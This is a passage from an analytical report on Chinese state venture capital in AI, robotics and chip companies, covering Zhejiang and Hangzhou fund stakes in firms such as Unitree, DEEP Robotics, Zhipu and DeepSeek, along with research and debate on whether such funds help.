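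Unitree's shares fell by about 19 percent on their second day of trading. Investors who bought at the listing were far more exposed to such swings than earlier investors. Adjusted for a later share split, the price was about 10.3 yuan a share in the January 2024 round and about 36.7 yuan in the June 2025 round. Unitree had warned before the listing that its growth was slowing. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue rose by 68 percent, but its adjusted profit fell by 53 percent because it was spending more on research and sales.

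### What the Zhejiang and Hangzhou stakes in Unitree may be worth

The prospectus labels only Shenzhen Capital Group and its subsidiary as state-owned shareholders. Other shareholders may also hold state money. Most sub-funds are limited partnerships, which Chinese rules do not class as state shareholders even when governments supply much of their capital.

Some of this money can be traced because Unitree's prospectus lists the partners of the funds run by its largest investors. Hangzhou Cultural and Creative Industry Venture Capital Management, whose name suggests that it belongs to the city, supplied 1.3 percent of the capital of Chengdu Longzhu, a fund linked to Meituan. Its share of the fund's stake is about 48,000 Unitree shares, worth 7.3 million yuan at the offer price. Nanjing's industry fund has an indirect stake about twelve times as large through one of the Matrix funds. The national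 social security fund supplied 27 percent of the same Matrix fund's capital, so it indirectly held about 628 million yuan of Unitree shares before it bought more at the listing.

If the provincial industry fund has a stake, it could be in one of four other funds that have Zhejiang or Hangzhou in their registered names. The prospectus does not list the partners of these four funds.

| Fund | When it entered | Share after listing | Value at the offer price (million yuan) |
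|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstone Growth (金石成长), run by CITIC Securities | January 2024 | 3.74% | 2,279 |
| Guanghe II (光合贰期) | September 2024 | 1.10% | 671 |
| Zhejiang Rongteng (浙江容腾) | Before 2023 | 1.07% | 652 |
| Rongteng No. 2 (容腾二号) | January 2024 | 0.83% | 506 |

Each 10 percent of these four funds' capital that came from the province or Hangzhou would give the government an indirect stake of 0.67 percent in Unitree, worth about 411 million yuan. If the province had money only in the two Rongteng funds and supplied 20 percent of each, its indirect stake would be 0.38 percent, worth about 232 million yuan. These amounts are before the managers' fees and share of the profit. They are also unrealized, since pre-listing shareholders generally have to wait a year after a listing to sell.

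A local name is weak evidence of government money, because funds often register wherever the tax terms are good. One partner in Zhejiang Rongteng was Sunon, a private furniture group. In March 2025 Shanghai Yayun (雅运股份) said in a stock exchange filing that it would buy 0.83 percent of the fund from Sunon for 10 million yuan, the amount Sunon had paid in. At the offer price, that stake included 5.4 million yuan of Unitree shares. The purchase price implies that the whole fund has about 1.2 billion yuan, so a provincial contribution of 20 percent would have been 240 million yuan, spread over all of the fund's companies.

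On this evidence, the provincial industry fund may well have money in Unitree, but it did not buy shares directly and was not one of the main investors. Its money would have been invested before 2023 if it went through Zhejiang Rongteng, or in 2024, when Meituan and other large investors were also buying, if it went through any of the other three funds.

### DEEP Robotics, BrainCo and Manycore

A team from Zhejiang University founded DEEP Robotics in 2017. The company sells mainly to industry, and one of its four-legged robots patrols hazardous areas of a Swiss nuclear power station, according to *宇树科技打新在即，背后具身智能浙江军团有多牛* (Chao News 潮新闻, 2026). It raised about 500 million yuan in its Series C round in late 2025 and began preparing to go public that December, according to *Six Little Dragons of Hangzhou file for IPO* (2025). DEEP Robotics is one of the "six little dragons", a group of prominent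 Hangzhou start-ups that also includes Unitree and Manycore.

Huang and Li add that DEEP then raised several hundred million yuan more in a final private round. In May 2026 the Shanghai exchange accepted its application to raise 2.5 billion yuan. The press specifically names only one state investor, a national fund called the National AI Industry Investment Fund. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* reports that it has invested in both DEEP and Galbot, but does not give the round or the amount.

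DEEP's and Manycore's listing documents should show whether the provincial fund owns shares in its own name. As with Unitree, they may not show how much provincial money is in a sub-fund. BrainCo is the least certain of the four, since no filing or dated investment supports the press lists.

### Hangzhou's investment in Zhipu

Zhipu (智谱) is a Beijing company that develops the GLM family of large language models. In March 2025, according to press reports, it raised more than 1 billion yuan in a round that included two Hangzhou state investors, the industry fund of the city's urban investment group and Shangcheng Capital, an investment company belonging to Shangcheng district.

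The size of each investor's stake is unknown because the reports do not give the valuation or how much each one contributed. Zhipu said it would use the money to develop its models and to serve businesses in Zhejiang and the wider Yangtze delta. This suggests that Hangzhou expected some local benefit, but there is no confirmed requirement for Zhipu to open an office or spend a set amount in the city.

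In the same month as Hangzhou's investment, state investors from Zhuhai and Chengdu reportedly agreed to put 500 million and 300 million yuan, respectively, into Zhipu. Within weeks, three cities had invested in a company based in a fourth. The national rules of January 2025 were meant to restrain this kind of competition, although buying shares in a company does not in itself break them.

### DeepSeek's financing

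DeepSeek, the most famous AI company in Hangzhou, grew without government equity. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and refused outside investors for years.

That changed in 2026, according to Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*. In mid-April, DeepSeek's reported valuation in a planned funding round was 10 billion dollars. By 6 May, the reported valuation had risen to between 45 and 50 billion dollars, and DeepSeek was reportedly seeking up to 7.35 billion dollars in new money. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the national chip fund often called the "Big Fund", was reportedly the lead investor. If DeepSeek raised the full amount on those terms, the new investors would own roughly 13 to 16 percent of the company, and Liang would keep control.

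Lazarus writes that DeepSeek has taken its first outside investment, but the valuation and fundraising target come from reports made while it was still raising the money. The final amount, the price and the full list of investors are unconfirmed. No Zhejiang or Hangzhou fund appears in the account, so there is no good evidence that either government invested directly in DeepSeek.

### Chip makers and the chip bonds

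The province's clearest large holdings are in chip manufacturing. Zhejiang Financial Holdings reported that in June 2024 it held 16.18 percent of Hangzhou Fuxin Semiconductor, which makes analog and power chips, and 16 percent of JCET Shaoxing, which packages chips. The holding company may own these shares directly or through the provincial industry fund. The province wholly owns both the holding company and the fund, so its stake is about the same either way.

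These stakes are much larger than any the province could plausibly have in Unitree. That makes sense, because factories need far more capital than a robotics start-up and fit the fund's category of strategic projects. But neither company designs AI chips. Their products may end up in robots or data centres, but calling the stakes AI investments would stretch the term.

Zhonghao Xinying (中昊芯英) is a Hangzhou company that designs AI processors. It is unconfirmed whether provincial or Hangzhou funds hold a stake in it.

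Zhejiang Financial Holdings put 260 million yuan into the second phase of the national chip fund in February 2024 and another 230 million in July. It planned to use nearly all of its January 2025 chip bond to replace the money spent on these two payments, so the bond freed up money without adding to its chip investments. An earlier chip bond, in October 2024, raised 300 million yuan for five years at 2.2 percent interest. At least 70 percent of that was meant for investing in young technology companies or replacing money already invested in them.

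Zhejiang Financial Holdings may own a tiny indirect share of DeepSeek. It would if the national chip fund invested in DeepSeek through its second phase, but the reports do not specify which phase took part, and the fund also has a newer third phase.

### Losses

Lists of the funds' investments name successful companies but do not mention failures. With more than 1,600 reported projects, the provincial industry fund must have had some, but no failed AI, robotics or chip investment has been confirmed. Zhejiang Financial Holdings warns bondholders that it could have to write down its stake in a company that suffers heavy losses, but it does not name any company at risk. Its investment income fell from 5.1 billion yuan in 2021 to 2.7 billion in 2023, but much of that income comes from banking and other financial businesses, so the drop is little indication of how its technology holdings performed.

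## Does state venture capital help AI firms? The evidence and the dispute

State-linked investors supply between 41 percent and more than 80 percent of the money in Chinese venture and private equity funds, depending on the measure. The lower figure comes from Ji Xing, a partner at the advisory firm Lighthouse Capital, quoted by the business news site KrASIA. It is the share of capital in yuan-denominated funds that came from state-backed and government-affiliated investors in 2023, up from 20 percent in 2014. The higher figure, which Yang took from the data firm Zero2IPO, covers only the first half of 2024. It measures commitments, not payments, and includes institutions that the state only partly owns.

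Suppose a 100 million yuan fund gets 40 million from a city government, 45 million from an insurer in which the state has a minority stake, and 15 million from a wealthy family. The state's share is 40 percent counting only the city and 85 percent counting the insurer too. This difference in counting probably explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, since Ji did not define "state-backed".

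According to Lighthouse's internal data, about one in three Chinese start-ups took money directly from a state investor between 2019 and 2023. Lazarus cites PitchBook data showing that government-linked investors joined fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. A deal counts even if the state supplied only a small part of the money.

The state's share would have risen even if the state had invested no more than before, because other investors withdrew. According to Groenewegen-Lau's *DeepSeek’s success masks China’s weakening innovation model* (2025), a commentary from the German research institute MERICS, venture investment in China fell by 32 percent in 2024 to 33 billion dollars, less than in Europe. Chinese AI deals have been worth 10 to 11 billion dollars a year since 2024, down from 23.3 billion in 2021. The United States has barred its investors from Chinese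 AI and chip companies since January 2025. In April 2026 China's planning agency told several AI companies to get clearance before accepting American money.

One of those companies was Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi chatbot. China Daily's *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (2026) reports that its new shareholders include a Beijing AI fund, a fund under Shanghai Guosheng Group and the state-owned operator China Mobile. But Meituan's venture arm led the round, and Alibaba and Tencent already held shares. Moonshot had raised more than $3.9 billion since the start of the year, so it depended little on the state for cash. China Mobile's computing power and hundreds of millions of customers may matter more to Moonshot than its money.

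### What the largest study found

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, by Beraja, Peng and two other economists (2024), provides the most detailed evidence on government funds and AI companies. They combined commercial investment databases with company registration records for 2000 to 2023. Most government money passes through other funds, so they traced it through up to four layers of funds and linked more than 90 percent of it to operating companies. Their data cover 1,863 government funds and 45,419 companies.

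The study's best-known figure is 912 billion dollars. Beraja and colleagues describe it in one place as the amount invested over a decade and in another as the funds' total capital. The second description fits their AI figures better. They found that government funds put 184 billion dollars into AI firms, or 23 percent of the total invested, which implies a total of about 800 billion. The rest of the 912 billion could be money that the funds had not yet invested or that the economists could not trace.

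Government venture money went to only 9,623 of the 1.4 million registered companies whose business descriptions contain terms such as "robotics", "big data" or "automation". These keywords are broad enough to include many companies that few people would call AI developers. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, the short summary from Stanford's China economy centre (SCCEI) that made the study more widely known, wrongly gives 1.4 million as the number of firms that received the AI money.

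Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly and are over-represented in poorer provinces relative to the number of AI firms there. The two kinds of fund also choose different companies. The table shows the study's estimates of how much funded AI firms differ from AI firms without venture money, after controlling for province and founding year.

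| Difference from AI firms without venture money | Government funds | Private funds |
|---|---|---|
| Software products before the investment | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Software products by 2023 | +7.4 | +17.6 |
| Growth in software products since the investment | +533% | +414% |

Government-backed firms grew faster partly because they started from a lower base. A firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from three to fifteen grows by 400 percent but adds more than twice as many products. By the study's estimates, private-backed firms pulled ahead of unfunded firms by about 14.5 products after the investment, while government-backed firms pulled ahead by about 6.3.

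### Whether the money caused the growth

The study doesn't show that government money made these firms grow. Beraja and colleagues compared firms of similar age and earlier output, but a fund manager who has met the founders and seen a prototype knows much more about a firm than that. In the study, firms with a government investor from their home region looked no better beforehand than firms with one from elsewhere, yet they later produced more software. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that local funds can spot promise that doesn't show up in the data. If so, some of the growth would have happened without the money.

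Software counts also don't show whether anyone bought the software, and a company with a government shareholder may have more reason to register it, for example to qualify for grants.

The evidence on who invests first has similar problems. Of the 4,115 AI firms with both government and private venture investors, about 71 percent received government money first. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat the government's choice as a signal, particularly for firms with little software to show. But the other 5,508 government-backed firms had no private venture investor by 2023, so government investment often did not attract private venture capital. And since about 80 percent of government investments in AI firms went through other funds, the firms were often chosen independently by a fund manager who had some state money.

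The signal was strongest when officials bought shares directly. Compared with an indirect investment by a government from elsewhere, a direct investment by a home-region government made later private investment 21 percentage points more likely, while an indirect one made it only 7 points more likely. Current policy nevertheless encourages venture funds to invest through sub-funds. Sub-fund managers may choose better companies, but other investors then learn less from the government's involvement. Officials may also reserve direct investments for companies that are already attractive.

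A stricter test would compare companies that narrowly won government money with companies that narrowly missed it. The closest study in the review by Lin Zhifan and Tang Zishen (2026), in *政府投资基金*, is by Wei Wei and colleagues, who used tax survey data to compare unlisted manufacturers backed by government funds with those backed by other venture investors. They found that government funds raised productivity, but mainly in the short term.

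Lin and Tang also warn that published research tends to report positive results. Many studies use listed companies because their data are easy to get, although more than 99.5 percent of government fund investments are in unlisted ones. Companies that reach the stock market have survived every earlier funding round, so studying them leaves out most failures.

That warning also affects the most favourable comparison with other countries. *Financing Technological Innovation in China* (Li and Ban, 2025), a Boston University working paper, compares China's guidance funds with state venture funds in Europe and South Korea. Li and Ban argue that European funds mostly reduce risk for private investors, while Chinese funds pursue targets for particular industries and restrict where the money goes. China can also turn the assets of state-owned companies into venture capital, which gives its funds far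 more to invest. Li and Ban judge the Chinese funds a "good enough" solution, flawed but effective. They base their judgement of effectiveness on a review of Chinese econometric studies, so any bias in those studies also affects their conclusion.

### The dispute over Hangzhou

The "six little dragons" are Unitree, DEEP Robotics, Manycore, DeepSeek, BrainCo and the video game developer Game Science. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* (2025) credits their success to decades of support from the province, the city and its districts. Groenewegen-Lau agrees that all six benefited from China's innovation policies but argues that they did not emerge through guidance funds or state procurement.

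These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Jamestown's evidence is mostly about grants, rent and research spending, which are not venture capital. Unitree was among the first thousand or so start-ups in Project Eagle, a Hangzhou programme from 2010 that gives young technology companies public funding. Xihu district offered digital content companies, such as game developers, up to three years of reduced or free rent. Jamestown does not identify a government fund that bought shares in any of the six.

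*Six Little Dragons* (Sun, 2026) quotes a stronger claim for the funds from Chen Li, a researcher at the Beijing think tank Anbound, who says that they filled a gap in early-stage investment and "significantly shaped the growth trajectory" of these companies. The order in which investors arrived does not support the claim for the two most famous companies. DeepSeek had no reported state investor until 2026. Unitree had two small Chinese state shareholders before 2023, but private venture firms supplied most of its early capital.

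The "4+1" funds cannot have helped found most of the six companies, because five were founded between 2011 and 2017, well before the funds launched. The sixth, DeepSeek, took no government equity when it started in 2023. Older provincial or city funds could have given DEEP, BrainCo or Manycore important early money, but without dates for those investments, Chen's claim remains untested for those three companies.

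Sun's article also includes a rival explanation from Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit, who argues that many of the founding teams came from Alibaba and brought its engineering culture with them. This may explain part of Hangzhou's talent pool, but it fits some of the companies poorly, since DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and DEEP out of Zhejiang University.

On the present evidence, Groenewegen-Lau is right about guidance funds and the origins of DeepSeek and Unitree. Jamestown may still be right that cheap premises and small grants helped some of the companies survive, but showing this would require comparing them with start-ups that received the same help and failed.

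### Idle money and duplicated funds

Guidance funds have often raised money and then left it unused. Luong and colleagues report that one in six of the provincial venture guidance funds that China's National Audit Office sampled in 2018 had never made an investment. Defenders usually reply that venture funds are supposed to invest gradually. An evaluation notice from Shanghai's finance bureau gives some support to both sides. The city's industrial upgrading fund received 1 billion yuan in 2017, and its average rate of use over the next three years was only 20 percent. By the end of 2024, however, it had paid 818.5 million yuan into 16 sub-funds, which had invested 16 billion yuan in total, including other investors' money. Only 167 million yuan had been returned by then.

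It is unclear whether Zhejiang's provincial industry fund has the same problem, because there is no confirmed figure for how much of its paid-in money has reached companies.

The evidence of duplication is stronger. Lin and Tang counted how many of ten popular fields, including AI and chips, each province's largest government fund listed as priorities. Zhejiang's fund listed seven, Shanghai's and Anhui's eight each, and Jiangsu's nine, so Zhejiang's and Jiangsu's must have at least six in common.

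Duplication also occurs within Zhejiang. Dushangang, a port town in the county-level city of Pinghu, drafted rules (*平湖市独山港经济开发区政府产业基金管理办法（试行）*) for its own 500 million yuan industry fund. The draft cites fund rules from Pinghu, the province, and Jiaxing, the larger city that oversees Pinghu. A company in the town could thus seek equity from four levels of local government.

Some overlap between funds is useful because a founder rejected by one can try another. The harm it does depends on the industry. Lin and Tang cite solar power, where local support helped China gain 70 percent of world capacity but also contributed to two decades of damaging price competition. Robot manufacturing could develop the same problem. Surplus AI software companies would waste engineers and computing power but would not leave idle production lines.

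### Early-stage risk and private investors

Many guidance funds are meant to support young companies but invest mostly in older ones. Luong and colleagues cite 2018 figures showing that seed and start-up companies received about 25 percent of guidance fund investments, and expanding or mature companies about 74 percent. One likely reason is that officials fear being blamed for losses.

The AI study suggests the opposite, because government funds backed firms that had less software than those backed by private funds. The two findings are compatible, since a company can be well established and still have little software. Fund design also matters. KrASIA reports that Shanghai's angel guidance fund, which exists to back young companies, had a portfolio of more than 1,400 companies, over 70 percent of which were still start-ups when it invested. Zhejiang has adopted early-stage quotas for some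 sub-funds, and Jiaxing's fund rules call for venture funds to invest early and in small companies. There is no comparable breakdown of the investments Zhejiang's funds have made.

Crowding out is a particular concern in a province like Zhejiang. Luong and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found guidance funds displaced private money in places with mature venture markets. A more recent paper in Lin and Tang's review found that government venture capital reduced entrepreneurship in fields that policy did not favour, an effect that does not appear in lists of funded companies.

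Defenders of the funds can cite the private investors who followed the government into AI firms, but those investors may have been willing to invest without it. Private demand for Unitree, for example, was already strong in January 2024, when Meituan was the largest investor. There is no direct measurement of how much the funds crowded out private investment in Zhejiang's AI companies.

### Buy-back demands on founders

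Many investment contracts require the company or its founder to buy back the investor's shares if the company misses a target, such as listing by a certain date. Suppose a city invests 20 million yuan in a robot start-up under a contract that requires a buy-back after five years at 8 percent simple interest if the company has not listed by then. If it misses that deadline, the company or its founder owes the city 28 million yuan. The equity investment has in effect become a debt, which the company probably cannot pay because it has spent the original 20 million on engineers and prototypes.

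He Jie, the political adviser whom Yang quotes, says that many government funds use such clauses and enforce them to satisfy auditors. He warns that a rush of these demands could disrupt companies and even whole emerging industries. Lin and Tang report that lawsuits are increasing every year. They expect the pressure to peak between 2024 and 2028, when funds from the 2016–2018 boom reach the end of their terms. Stock market listings accounted for nearly 40 percent of the exits in their data, and regulators slowed new listings from 2023.

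Private investors, including Unitree's, use these clauses too. The clauses can also protect the public from founders who take the money and neglect the business. A private fund can waive its claim if it still believes in the company, but an official who does so may have to justify the decision to an auditor. The national policy of tolerating normal losses should make officials less afraid to waive claims, but only if auditors apply it.

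There is little evidence from Zhejiang. Luong and colleagues quote a 2016 newspaper interview in which the head of a Hangzhou food company said another business had applied to a local guidance fund and found it would have to repay the money within two years. There is no confirmed court case in which a Zhejiang government fund demanded a buy-back from an AI founder.

### Political influence over companies

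Groenewegen-Lau argues that guidance funds allocate money on political grounds and that many of their projects fail to advance innovation. Officials do take part in investment decisions. In a 2019 Zero2IPO survey cited by Luong and colleagues, finance or state-asset departments had final approval over investments in 29 percent of guidance funds and held seats on the investment committee in 25 percent. Liang Sumin, a partner at Inno Investment Bank, told KrASIA that state investors usually attach conditions on jobs, taxes and local output, and that many decisions must be approved at a meeting of senior officials.

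These conditions can hurt a company even if the investment itself is sound. A robot maker might open a second factory to satisfy a city when it would do better to expand the first. Some private funds avoid state partners for this reason, according to a field experiment by Colonnelli, Li and Liu that Lin and Tang cite.

The growth of government-backed AI firms is evidence against the strongest criticism, that officials simply give money to their friends. Beraja and colleagues add that, for firms with little software, private investors responded about equally whether a direct investment came from the firm's home-region government or an outside one. They conclude that local favouritism is probably not the main factor, though they do not rule out corruption or the value of political connections.

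The clearest audit finding from Zhejiang concerns too little control. In 2017 the provincial government reported that the manager of an industry sub-fund in Kaihua county had used 90.8 million yuan to buy shares in companies already trading on the national over-the-counter market, which was not the fund's purpose. Removing officials from investment decisions therefore has its own risk, because a manager may prefer easy purchases to the young companies the government wanted to support. The case did not involve AI, and it is too old to show how the current funds operate.

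### Rich provinces and poor ones

Start-ups in poor provinces have fewer alternatives to state money. Beraja and colleagues found almost no private venture funds in many of these provinces, and home-region governments supplied a larger share of the government money that AI firms there received. A government fund there is therefore more likely to finance a company that nobody else would fund. In Hangzhou, by contrast, a promising AI founder can approach Alibaba, Meituan and dozens of venture firms.

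But poor provinces also find it harder to use the money well. Lin and Tang found that central and western provinces had set up many funds relative to the size of their economies, but had few successful exits and low returns. If a province has only a handful of good AI companies, managers who must invest locally are more likely to back weak ones. Zhejiang's funds can invest locally without lowering their standards, so they will probably report better returns, even if many of their companies would have grown anyway.

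Zhejiang's need for state funds has probably increased since 2021, because foreign investors have left and private ones have less to invest. The need is still small in the later rounds of companies such as Unitree or Moonshot, where large private investors compete to invest. State money is more likely to matter for a chip or robotics company that needs a laboratory and years of testing before its first sale, or for a university team with no track record. A provincial fund that wanted to add to private investment would put most of its money into such companies and teams, and would accept more failures than if it joined a popular company's last round before a listing.
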